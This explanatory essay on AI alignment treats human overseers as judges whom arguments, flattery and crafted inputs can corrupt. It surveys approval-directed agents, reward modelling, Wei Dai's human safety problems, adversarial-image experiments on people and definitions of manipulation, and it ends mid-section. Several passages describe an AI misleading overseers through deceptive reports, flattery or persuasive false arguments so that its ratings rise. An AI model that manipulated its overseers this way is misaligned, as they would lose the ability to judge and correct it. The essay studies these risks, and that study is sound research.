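# Human overseers as systems that arguments and inputs can corrupt

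## The overseer, the approval signal and the worry about corruption

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, an overseer is a person, or a person with helpers, whose judgement of an AI's actions trains the AI or defines its target. Corruption of an overseer is a change in that judgement, or in the values behind it, caused by a process that does not track what is true or good. An argument that persuades without giving good reasons can cause such a change, as can an emotional appeal, an addictive product or a sudden gain in power. Any AI system that relies on human supervision is somewhat exposed to this risk. Systems whose only aim is the overseer's approval are the most exposed, because anything that distorts the overseer's judgement also distorts the AI's aim.

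### Approval as the target

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out a design of this kind in December 2014. He imagined a human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a* = argmax_a E[r(a)]

Here r(a) is Hugh's considered rating of action a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the expectation given what Arthur knows. An AI that chooses this way is approval-directed. A goal-directed AI takes the action that best serves its own goal, whatever anyone would think of the action. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur makes the moves that win, while an approval-directed Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good.

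The rating in the formula is hypothetical. Arthur does not have to ask Hugh anything, because it predicts what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano restated the idea about a year later in *Abstract approval-direction*, where Arthur maximises how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection". He concedes that a formal version needs formal definitions of both the operator and the reflection.

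Arthur acts well only where an action looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well the design works. Christiano accepted this limitation because he thought mistakes in the set-up would do little harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will be careless too, and people would soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has an incentive to hide the fault. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design, or even a change of overseer, so an early mistake need not be permanent.

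Both advantages depend on what kind of mistakes Hugh makes. Christiano wrote that people would notice the fault quickly unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed it. He also wrote that an approval-directed system inherits its stability from its overseer, who may change while keeping the same values. When an overseer is corrupted, the values change too.

Ordinary bad rating is a milder problem than corruption, as one of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Suppose there is also a longer, safe road. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the safe road 0.01, so Arthur crosses. For Arthur to choose the safe road, Hugh would have to rate it at about 0.99 even when the bridge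 is sound. Hugh has used the scale badly, but nobody has misled him, and he can use it better once someone explains the problem. If his values had shifted, he would see nothing to correct in the same ratings.

### Training on ratings

Arthur was a thought experiment, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, builds something similar from real ratings. People score or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. A learning algorithm then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it as a general research direction. They did so because users understand only implicitly what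 they want, which makes a suitable reward function hard to write down.

Human judgement supplies the target in both cases, but Hugh has hours and understands the situation, whereas a real rater has to answer by the time the job requires. The systems also use that judgement differently. Arthur consults a prediction of Hugh's approval each time it acts, but a model trained on ratings may never represent anyone's approval. It keeps whatever dispositions earned high scores, and those may include dispositions that worked by affecting the rater. Christiano himself moved towards this setting. In 2014 he doubted that anyone could get an approval-directed agent from a search that evaluates only behaviour, but he later withdrew the doubt. His *Concrete approval-directed agents* assumes a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward within separate trials.

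A reward model can make mistakes that people would not, and one remedy relies on human raters as the final check. When the trained system produces outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, raters mark them down, and their ratings improve the reward model. The cycle repeats until few such outputs remain. This works only if the raters recognise the outputs' flaws. If an output misleads the raters too, they don't correct the error, and further rounds reinforce it.

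### One turn of the loop

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano gave an example of where oversight can go wrong. An AI proposes a way to build a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that its overseer cannot follow. The overseer can approve the proposal and see whether the results are good, or refuse it. If he refuses everything he does not understand, he permanently rules out a large range of things the AI could do.

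Suppose the overseer reads the accelerator proposal and rates it highly, and his rating shapes the next proposal. His judgement could be altered at several points in this process. One is the argument he reads, because the system he is judging wrote it. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a proposed aid, in which the system also produces a report to help the overseer evaluate its work. Researchers call the problem of getting a useful report informed oversight. Such a report could reveal the accelerator's flaws, but it comes from the same system, and the overseer would approve the work as readily with a misleading report as with an honest one if he could not tell them apart.

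The rating step can also go wrong, because a threat, a confusing screen or fatigue can make the overseer enter a number that doesn't match what he believes. The approved action then has effects, and some of them reach the overseer before he rates again. If the accelerator works, for example, he may come to trust arguments he cannot follow. That trust may be reasonable if the AI's record is good. It may also be a habit he learned from the AI's successes on easy questions, one that will mislead him on a hard question. Either way, he judges the second proposal by a different standard, and training then extends that standard to the AI's behaviour in cases he never sees.

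Giving the overseer longer to think does not remove the difficulty. Christiano's 2014 proposal listed as a possible pitfall that a very long period of reflection might itself change the overseer's priorities, for instance by convincing him that he lives in a simulation. Christiano preferred to ask what the overseer, Hugh, would say after a few hours at his desk in normal conditions. This stays close to ordinary life but leaves Hugh less time to find a subtle flaw.

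### Some terms from machine learning

Learned systems can fail because of adversarial examples and distributional shift. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a system err, often through a change that looks harmless. For example, changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can lead an image classifier to name the wrong object. A distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now faces. In an example from the Future of Life Institute, a classifier that learned about cats from pictures of house cats and dogs may have no basis for deciding that a wild cat is a cat.

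The other terms belong to Christiano's later programme for building capable AI out of human judgement. A corrigible system is disposed to help people stay informed, in control and able to correct it. Its designers can therefore start with an imperfect understanding of what people want and improve it later. Amplification combines many copies of an overseer or AI assistant to answer questions that one alone could not. One copy splits a question into parts, others answer the parts, and the first combines the answers. Distillation trains a single faster model to reproduce what the group does. Copies of that model can then form the next, more capable group.

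In an exchange in December 2018, Christiano distinguished two roles for people in this programme. Some teach the system what corrigible reasoning looks like, and others later use the finished system to get what they want. He pictured the first person as something like a Google engineer and the second as a visitor to Google's website. A fault in the engineer's judgement spreads through everything the system learns, and Christiano agreed that alignment requires dealing with it, by training people and by using them in ways that tolerate the faults that remain. A highly trained supervisor can't stand in for the visitors, because the AI is there to serve their wishes. For visitors, he suggested research on which pressures corrupt values, AI systems that are better at helping people work out what they want, and safer default settings in products that could manipulate people.

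### Where the worry came from

Christiano raised an early form of this worry in the 2014 proposal. He noted that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he did not understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. His answer then was to make Arthur's internal reasoning steps subject to approval as well, so that Arthur would not look for errors in the ratings.

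In October 2016 Christiano wrote that any particular way of eliciting human judgement will behave surprisingly badly on many inputs, because of trickery, threats, bugs in the interface or stranger causes. If developers aggressively optimise something to earn a person's approval, he argued, the process will probably find those inputs. An AI trained to imitate the person or to win their approval would inherit the weakness. Christiano was treating the human as a component with vulnerabilities, much as a security engineer treats a program. He gave this weakness as the reason to look for security amplification, a way of combining agents so that the group is harder to attack than any member.

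By April 2018 Wei Dai, a long-standing critic and correspondent of Christiano's on these questions, had posed a dilemma in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. A system that learns from a person in large chunks risks corrupting the person and then learning the corrupted version, while one that learns in small chunks misses information it needs.

In two posts in December 2018, Dai extended the claim from Christiano's programme to AI safety in general. He argued that machine learning systems have trouble with adversarial examples and distributional shifts, and that there is no obvious reason to expect human values to avoid similar trouble. He called such failures human safety problems. He complained that designers tend to assume the human is safe and then try to show that the AI added to the human is safe too. The wiki page *Human safety problem*, which collects sources for the phrase, quotes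 a description of a system that is "safe" only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. The page also links to a comment on the forum announcement of the reward-modelling paper by Leike and colleagues.

Dai asked why he seemed to be the first to publicise such an obvious parallel. His earlier attempts to raise it had mostly met with silence. One reply was that people had discussed the same issue for years under other headings, such as whether humans could safely play their part in amplification. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that forum readers tend to comment when they disagree, so silence was weak evidence of agreement. Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, but he doubted that the comparison with machine learning added much. He also considered the problem a lower priority for his own work than Dai did. They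 disagreed partly about how wide a range of inputs humans can judge soundly.

The subject has stayed small. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page was still a stub about seven years after the two posts it lists were published. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes distributional shift as a source of human safety problems, as well as intentional or unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

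### Dai's two problems

The first problem concerns well-intentioned AIs. An AI that faithfully serves its users could give them so much power so quickly, or put them in such new circumstances, that their moral development fails to keep up and their values give nearly random answers. It could offer options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as much stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. In trying to find out what people most want, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral or philosophical arguments, perhaps because a user sincerely asked for the best argument available. Dai granted that new technologies would cause some of this without AI, but he expected AI to make it worse by speeding up such technologies more than it speeds up the understanding of how to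 handle them.

A commenter objected to Dai that an AI which shares its user's values would also share the wish not to have those values corrupted, and would be clever enough to avoid corrupting them. Dai answered that many users lack this wish or have it only weakly, and that their AIs would reflect their level of concern. Even a careful user is at risk, because his AI will meet choices it cannot settle alone, and asking him about them may corrupt him. A very cautious AI will do little or choose badly, while a less cautious one may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

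Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AIs serving different owners, each owner has a reason to use an AI to shift other people's values in his own favour, even if the others lose more than he gains. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence, because an AI can learn to attack by trial and error. The attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new values or started to behave more profitably for the attacker. A defender has no comparable test, because nobody has a clear rule for telling manipulation from useful information. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the attack, but also the conversation through which people improve their views. Having an AI block every message that might change a person's values therefore works only for people whose values are simple and fixed, not for those who think their values still need work.

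Shah asked why value corruption deserved special attention among the many ways competing AI systems could harm one another's owners. Dai replied that AIs might settle most conflicts by agreement, perhaps even by merging, but that the terms would depend on the balance of power beforehand, and the contest over values would put people who are unsure what is right at a disadvantage. Dai presented no experiments on either problem in 2018. He reasoned from machine learning and familiar human failings, and established that a well-aligned AI would not by itself make people safe from either problem.

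### What could show that approval was corrupt

A commenter on the second post raised a harder difficulty. An image classifier errs when its label differs from what is in the picture, but on many views of ethics, there is no independent fact against which to check human values. If an AI's task is to serve a person's values, those values are the standard of correctness, and it is unclear what it could mean for the standard to be wrong. Another reader posed this as a dilemma. If people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, no one can solve the problem, and if they can identify them, their complete values were never wrong.

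Dai had no formal answer. He relied on the intuition that a person's values make sense only in a limited range of situations, so an AI should not treat whatever the person says outside that range as what he really wants. He also thought philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the sensible part to new cases. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a person can miss an error at one time and recognise it at another. For example, someone may realise on Tuesday that a salesman deceived him on Monday. But this helps only if the overseer is in better condition when he reconsiders, and the AI has some reason to trust his later verdict over his earlier one.

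*The self-unalignment problem* describes a person as a system whose parts want different things and whose stated preferences come from an imperfect process of combining them. An AI that aligns with those stated preferences will systematically neglect some of the parts. Flattery or a frightening story can change which part prevails without changing any of the parts.

An approval-directed AI takes the action with the highest expected rating from its overseer. It has no other standard, so it treats a corrupted overseer's rating exactly as it treats a sound one. Calling a rating corrupt requires a standard that the rating itself does not supply. That standard could be an earlier or later judgement, another person's judgement, or a rule about which ways of changing the overseer's mind are legitimate. Every proposed protection against corruption therefore has to explain where its standard comes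 from.

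## Whether human judgement fails the way image classifiers do

How much protection an overseer needs depends on where human judgement fails and how often. In the discussion that followed Dai's posts of December 2018, nearly everyone accepted that some inputs make people behave badly. Dai went further, because the comparison with machine learning had persuaded him that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, "with a lot of bad behavior all around that region". He had previously thought that people probably have something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases.

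### Why the strong claim calls for more distrust

Both claims predict that an overseer will rate summaries of news articles well enough, because people have read and judged such things all their lives. The predictions differ if his employer then moves him to proposals for new forms of government, or for software that may be conscious. If people have only scattered bugs, he will judge most of the new proposals soundly, and his record on the summaries is fair evidence that he will. If sound judgement ends a short way past the familiar, he will misjudge many of them, and his record is no evidence either way because it covers only familiar material.

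Invented figures can illustrate the size of the difference. An overseer who misjudges one unfamiliar proposal in a thousand has about a 90% chance of judging a hundred of them without a mistake. If he instead misjudges half of them, he will make about fifty mistakes and won't know which of his judgements are wrong.

The claims also call for different precautions. If the overseer's faults are bugs, designers can list them and guard against each, for instance by filtering out threats, and add new faults as they find them. Under the strong claim the list has no end, so designers would have to describe the region where the overseer is reliable and keep him inside it. Dai's account is that this region is hard to define. Even without an attacker, a helpful AI could push the overseer out of it just by bringing him something new.

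Adversarial examples and failures under distributional shift also differ in their distance from the training data. Shah observed that adversarial examples lie very close to it, since the altered photograph is almost identical to one that the classifier labels correctly. Failures under distributional shift can lie much further out. Dai's claim about a small region is mostly about distance. A person might judge familiar cases reliably, with no hidden gaps, and still fail on very unfamiliar ones, or might have gaps everywhere and do no worse on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Most experiments on people have used small changes to familiar pictures, so they are better evidence about gaps than about distance.

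### Whether explicit reasoning is an exception

Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. A fooled classifier may confidently label a picture of an elephant as a clock, but people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know, so they should be able to notice that an input is odd. Shah was willing to accept the strong claim for quick, intuitive value judgements, which he expected to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside present-day environments. He did not find it obvious for explicit reasoning, which has worked well in areas far from the settings in which humans evolved, such as tax law and orbital mechanics.

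If Shah is right, some proposals for oversight rest on the sounder part of human judgement. In the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of research in the field, he noted that amplification and debate both depend on explicit human reasoning and not on intuition. (Debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a human judge.)

Dai answered that explicit reasoning may well reach correct judgements given enough time and enough discussion with friendly people, but that it can be wrong very often in the short and even the medium run. He added that eventual success might be limited to the small fraction of people who are especially good at reasoning. He also thought reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, which are the persuasive but wrong arguments he had warned about in his posts. Shah agreed on balance, but still thought that the record of explicit reasoning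 made the case against it less clear than the case against intuition.

That record comes largely from subjects in which results reveal mistakes. An engineer learns of bad reasoning about a bridge when it cracks, but someone who reasons badly about what future people deserve may never find out. Success in engineering is therefore limited evidence about moral argument, even when the same person does both. Dai's condition about time also matters, because a rater with a quota does not have the months it might take to find the flaw in a clever argument.

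Christiano asked what the analogy contained beyond the weak claim. He thought the available remedies and the details of the problem were quite different from those for security flaws in machine learning. He may have been thinking of the tools engineers have for fixing classifiers. They can calculate how each pixel affects a classifier's output, generate thousands of failures overnight, retrain the classifier on them and compare the new version with the old. Nobody can do this to a person, or return a person to how they were before a bad experience. The remedies for people include training, rest, second opinions and rules about what salesmen may do.

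Dai replied that the analogy had changed his estimates, because it called for much greater distrust of humans and made the problem look harder to solve or avoid. This does not refute Christiano's point about remedies, since a comparison can show how bad a problem is without showing how to fix it. Christiano granted that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. Another participant agreed that people's judgement might fail critically outside some range of comprehensible situations, and had already allowed for such "corrupt states" in theoretical work on learning agents.

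Shah also suggested that researchers could postpone the problem if they improved safety in step with capability. Dai found this reasonable but wanted them at least to acknowledge that someone would have to solve it. Postponing it is safest if the overseer's inputs change slowly and his judgement declines gradually, so that people notice while the decline is still small. It is much riskier if his judgement fails abruptly, or if he stays confident when it fails.

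### Intuition and reasoning as checks on each other

Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms that people already have. A commenter called cousin_it took the opposite view, that reflection goes astray and low-level instinct is the safety check. For example, someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, yet feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. On cousin_it's view, instinct is the better guide in that case.

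Dai replied that gut instincts are learned from a very narrow set of cases and are unreliable outside it. He asked the commenter to imagine playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is all right to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps, whether saving still helps if the player never means to resume, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies of the game elsewhere in the galaxy. Dai added that refusing to shut anything down is not a safe answer, because if shutting down is acceptable, the player may waste resources that could have done more good.

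Another commenter tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who holds that the great wrong is the irreversible destruction of something unique. Under this principle, the player may not simply shut the game down, but he may save it and stop if there is some chance of resuming. He may also delete identical copies if he needs the resources.

Dai then offered a counterexample to the principle. Two isolated computers each hold one creature, and one creature can press a button to blow up the other's computer for a small reward. Aaronson's reason against deleting a mind is that the rest of society loses an irreplaceable store of knowledge. The creature with the button never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing and the principle permits the killing. In a second version, the creature with the button can read the other's experiences, and the other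 is suffering terribly with no end in sight. The principle now forbids ending the suffering, because the record of those experiences is valuable. Dai thought both answers left out what the creatures feel. The commenter replied that the principle made sense in many real-life situations and was never meant to cover every imaginable one.

In this exchange, the original questions had no ready intuitive answer, so someone supplied a theory, and an intuition about suffering then showed where the theory failed. Dai similarly came to describe quick intuition and slow reasoning as safety checks for each other. When the two disagree, a person feels confusion that serves as a warning.

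He also listed ways the check can fail. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true often both feels that it is and finds arguments for it, so intuition and reasoning are wrong in the same direction. A person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even when the warning comes, it is unclear what a person confused about his own values can safely do. An overseer in that position still has to enter a number or refuse to. Dai thought that much of the time the check stops other people from exploiting such weaknesses, and suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where it failed. He doubted that it would hold against an AI searching much harder for weak points than any human propagandist can.

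Dai wondered whether anyone had tried the same idea on machines, with different kinds of system checking one another. Shah had heard from colleagues that adversarial examples made for one neural network tend to fool networks of other designs, so a committee of networks mostly does not help. He had also heard that some researchers had trained separate detectors for altered images, and that methods similar to labelling a picture by its closest known neighbours seemed more robust. He did not know whether anyone had combined those methods with neural networks.

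A second checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose intuition and reasoning each miss one bad argument in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one in a hundred will get past both, but if they miss the same arguments, one in ten still will. The same experiences and wishes shape a person's intuition and reasoning, so their mistakes are probably somewhat related. An adversary that tests its arguments on the whole person will keep the ones that get past both.

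### Pictures that mislead people who see them briefly

Shah mentioned that when his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, discussed adversarial examples for humans, they usually meant vision rather than values. Vision is much easier to test, because there is a correct answer to whether a photograph shows a cat.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether pictures made to fool machines also mislead people. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the original photograph. They could not define an adversarial example as an input on which a machine disagrees with humans, because that definition would rule out adversarial examples for humans.

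To make the pictures, they started with a photograph X and a wrong label y, and searched for an altered photograph X′ that solves

minimise −log P(y | X′), with max |X′ − X| = ε

P(y | X′) is the probability that a classifier gives to the wrong label, and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel. Minimising the expression makes the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. The researchers could not run this search on a human brain, because it requires knowing how each pixel affects the answer, so they ran it on ten neural networks at once, reasoning that a picture which fools many systems is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does. They set ε at 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which was large enough for people to notice the change but, in their judgement, too small to alter what the picture showed.

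Thirty-eight people then sat in a dimmed room and saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by random patterns to cut short further visual processing. They chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping the alteration keeps its overall strength, but it no longer matches the picture. On two networks that had not been used in the search, the unflipped alterations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

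People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or the flipped controls. The difference from the controls was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. In another condition neither label was right. People might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted label more often than chance in all three groups. Making the pictures harder to see could explain extra mistakes, but not a preference for the targeted label. People also answered faster where the alterations worked better, as they might if the alterations made them more confident.

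*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an error rate between 4 and 9 percentage points higher on altered pictures than on flipped controls. Its first experiment had the same design, number of people and kinds of picture as the earlier study, so it may well use the same data and not be an independent confirmation.

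An earlier version of the 2018 paper had a broader title, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, without "time-limited". In it, Elsayed and colleagues said that most of their pictures fooled people only when shown briefly, but one, a cat altered to look like a dog, kept a strong effect however long people looked. They also found that the more networks an altered cat had to fool, the more dog-like it looked to people. This fits the idea that a search against many judges finds weaknesses they share. However, the researchers warned that the picture may simply be becoming a picture of a dog, in which case people who call it a dog are not mistaken.

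### Small changes without a time limit

An overseer can look for longer than a fifteenth of a second, so the later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues are closer to an overseer's situation. The researchers showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, let them look for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like some target, such as a cat. In one experiment the photograph showed the target, and they had altered one version to make the networks more likely to label it as the target and the other to make them less likely to. Another used a photograph of something else and compared an alteration towards the target with its mirror image. A third compared alterations towards two different wrong labels. The largest change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 on the same brightness scale, compared with 32 in the earlier work.

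Between 389 and 396 people took part in each experiment. They favoured the same version as the networks, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first of these experiments and 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias appeared for every target the researchers tried and grew with the size of the alteration. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of both studies, put the bias at 2 to 3% for the smallest changes.

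The researchers deliberately made these choices close. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not decide from the obvious content of the picture. The researchers wrote that under ordinary viewing, people follow the main content so strongly that they ignore the rest. Nobody in these experiments mistook a vase for a cat. The bias would matter to an overseer who compares two nearly equal outputs, and a training process that repeats such comparisons many times could learn it.

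The researchers also gave people unlimited time on a task with a correct answer, telling cats from dogs. People were wrong 13.5% of the time with the stronger alterations, against 8.9% for the controls, so extra time did not remove the difference. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the alteration may have partly covered up the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. If so, people were judging a damaged picture, which is much less troubling than a hidden flaw in perception.

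Other researchers had disagreed about how similarly people and machines see adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to a wide range of fooling images, including collages and patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

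This criticism counts most against experiments in which people guess what a machine would answer. It counts less against the work of Veerabadran and colleagues, who made subtle changes to natural photographs and compared them with mirrored controls, although their participants also chose between two fixed options. Together, the experiments support the conclusion that some of what misleads image classifiers also influences people, weakly and in the same direction. This is more specific than the weak claim, but it falls far short of showing that bad judgement surrounds a small region of good judgement.

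People may be vulnerable to adversarial examples of their own even if those made for machines affect them only weakly. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical claim by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it sometimes errs on ordinary noisy inputs and those inputs can vary in very many ways. People do err on ordinary inputs, so the claim would apply to them. Their adversarial examples could differ from a machine's, and a search run on neural networks would miss weaknesses that only people have.

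### Adversaries fitted to people

A more direct attack would be trained on responses from the people or animals it is meant to affect. Veerabadran and colleagues describe work by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys and then used it to alter images. Both monkeys and people responded to the altered images as the network predicted. However, the changes were not subtle, and a person could have guessed how others would respond.

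Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) studied choice rather than perception. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, they trained an adversary that steered people's choices in simple tasks. Because an experimenter can record each choice, a system can learn which moves lead to a target choice, much as Dai expected attackers to do. Such steering need not exploit a flaw in reasoning or change the person's values. An adversary that controls what a person sees of two options can make the worse one look better, and choosing it is then a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

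Sohl-Dickstein drew a bolder conclusion in his talk, saying that one of his largest fears about AI was the targeted manipulation of people. He thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that could use the history of his online activity to generate video, sound and text aimed at his own brain. He offered the picture experiments as a motivating example. They show that the effect is possible in principle, but not that it grows to anything like that size. A bias of 2 or 3 points in choosing between two nearly identical pictures is much weaker than control over what someone buys or believes. His other example, that he sometimes loses two hours to scrolling through Twitter, is closer to what he fears, but it is an anecdote about one person's habits.

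### From pictures to an overseer's verdict

An overseer can work through a problem, check premises, consult a colleague and return to the question the next day. The people in the unlimited-viewing experiments could take as long as they liked to judge a picture, but they could do none of these things. The experiments therefore do not test Shah's main reply, in which he expected explicit reasoning to notice what intuition misses. They also do not test Dai's answer that an argument could mislead reasoning the way an altered picture misleads perception.

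These researchers also did not test experts who knew what kind of attack to expect and had practised spotting it. Warning might help a great deal, because someone who knows that an adversary wrote an argument can decline to act on it. But the warning could also make an overseer reject sound proposals. An experiment would have to count those rejections as well as successful attacks, because otherwise an overseer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

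Considered moral judgement is the hardest to test. Elsayed and colleagues could score their participants because each picture began as a photograph with an agreed label, and they remarked that showing that people with no time limit had been fooled would require a better standard than human labels. For values, an experimenter would first have to decide when a changed judgement counts as corrupted. The experimenter could begin with cases in which people already agree about the answer, such as whether a plainly cruel act is wrong, and see whether a skilled adversary can talk them out of it. This would test for failures in familiar cases. The strong claim is mainly about unfamiliar ones, such as Dai's game with its sentient creatures, where the experimenter would have no agreed answers to score against.

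## How corrupting an overseer differs from persuading one

An overseer who changes his mind after hearing an argument may have been corrupted or may have learned something. One of Dai's readers objected that a person's values seem to be their own standard of correctness, which leaves no obvious way to tell corruption from learning.

### Whether values can be wrong about themselves

The reader developed this objection in an exchange with Dai. The reader argued that someone who justifies one value by appealing to another shows only that the other value is the basic one. Basic values are therefore arbitrary in the sense that no reasons support them. The reader also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. If someone later persuaded the reader to prefer one, the reader's beliefs about the situations would probably have changed, not the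 reader's values. Even a random ranking would be correct by the values that produced it.

Dai replied that values make sense only in a limited range of situations, and he assumed that they behave almost randomly outside it. He thought people could recognise degrees of arbitrariness. Values about familiar situations learned in childhood, and values with a deep philosophical justification, such as valuing pleasant experiences, seem less arbitrary than a value someone holds because a cosmic ray once hit their brain. Dai thought a random extension of someone's values to strange situations was more like the cosmic ray's effect.

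The point about indifference led Dai to adjust this picture. He suggested that values apply to a person's mental models of the world, not directly to the world. If a situation is too alien, the person can't form a model of it and so can't evaluate it. An adversary could then attack the way people build their models. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities work like this, as adversarial examples for the part of the mind that estimates how much good an action does.

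With this adjustment, some apparent failures of value count as failures of belief. A donor who supports a useless charity because of its moving photographs still wants to help people but is mistaken about whether he is helping. What the charity achieves is a matter of fact, so the objection does not apply to him. It applies only where someone understands the situation correctly and the verdict still seems wrong.

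Even there, a person's answers can conflict with a standard he holds himself. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than when the surgeon says that 10% die. The risk is the same, and most patients would agree that the wording should not determine their choice. A patient who would accept the operation under one description and refuse it under the other has made a mistake by his own standard, and we can say so without appealing to an objective morality.

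The same check could test Dai's claim about unfamiliar situations. An experimenter could ask people about the sentient creatures in his computer game, varying only the wording and order of the questions. Indifferent people would say they did not mind either way. People whose values had stopped making sense might give a firm but different answer each time, and an approval-directed AI would take each answer as its target. Dai offered no such measurements, so "almost randomly" remains a conjecture about how people would answer.

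Consistency is also not enough for soundness, since a committed member of a cult may give the same answers however the questions are worded. Dai relied on more than consistency when he said he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, such as those who want only to maximise the complexity of the universe or the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. Such people might be consistent, and they could say that Dai's values were the wrong ones. If corruption means movement away from the right values, someone has to decide which values are right. The alternative is to define corruption by how the change comes about, whatever values the person ends up with.

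### Three cases and four criteria

Philosophers trying to define manipulation have worked on a similar question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) begins with ten tactics someone might use to change another person's plans after honest reasons have failed. They include charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and making the person doubt their own judgement. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common. Their proposals suggest four possible criteria for corruption: the influence bypasses or subverts reasoning, it is hidden, it does not track the truth, or the person would reject it if they understood how it worked.

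Three invented cases can show where the criteria give different results. In the first, an AI writes in its report to an overseer that few reviewers would have grasped the merits of its plan as quickly as he has, and he rates the plan higher.

In the second case, the overseer has always thought fish pain doesn't matter. The AI gives him good evidence that fish feel pain, and points out that he objects to pain in every other animal that feels it. He changes his mind, and his ratings of fishing policies change too. In this example, the argument is sound.

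In the third case, the AI argues that deleting one of two identical minds harms nobody. It wrongly infers that because the minds are exactly alike, they are one and the same, but the overseer and his colleagues search for a month without finding the mistake.

| Criterion | Flattery | Sound argument about fish | False argument about identical minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses or subverts reasoning | Subverts it | No | Disputable |
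| Is hidden | Sometimes | No, but the reason for choosing it may be | The mistake is hidden, the influence is not |
| Does not track the truth | Yes | Depends on the source | Yes |
| The person would reject it if he understood it | Usually | Usually not | Only if understanding it includes seeing the mistake |

### Influence on reasoning and hidden influence

If bypassing reason means leaving it out entirely, the criterion covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis as popular stories portray them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's tactics would qualify, because the woman he is trying to influence is still deliberating. Flattering an overseer would not qualify either, since the overseer is also still deliberating.

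A looser definition counts every non-rational influence as corruption. That includes flattery, but also graphic smoking warnings, appeals to imagine oneself in someone else's place, and dressing well for an interview. Under this definition, an AI could not show an overseer photographs of a famine before he rated a relief plan, even though they might help him understand what was at stake.

Several philosophers ask instead whether an influence makes deliberation worse. Jason Hanna describes manipulation, or some types of it, as intentionally using non-rational means that make deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators use a person's reasoning to make him fall short, and that someone can fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. The flattered overseer could do this by rating a good plan correctly, but partly because of the compliment. A system that learned from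 his rating might learn to flatter.

On these accounts, flattery subverts reasoning and the sound argument does not. The false argument is harder to classify because the overseer reasoned carefully and asked for help but still reached a false conclusion. One could call that a failure of his reasoning or just bad luck.

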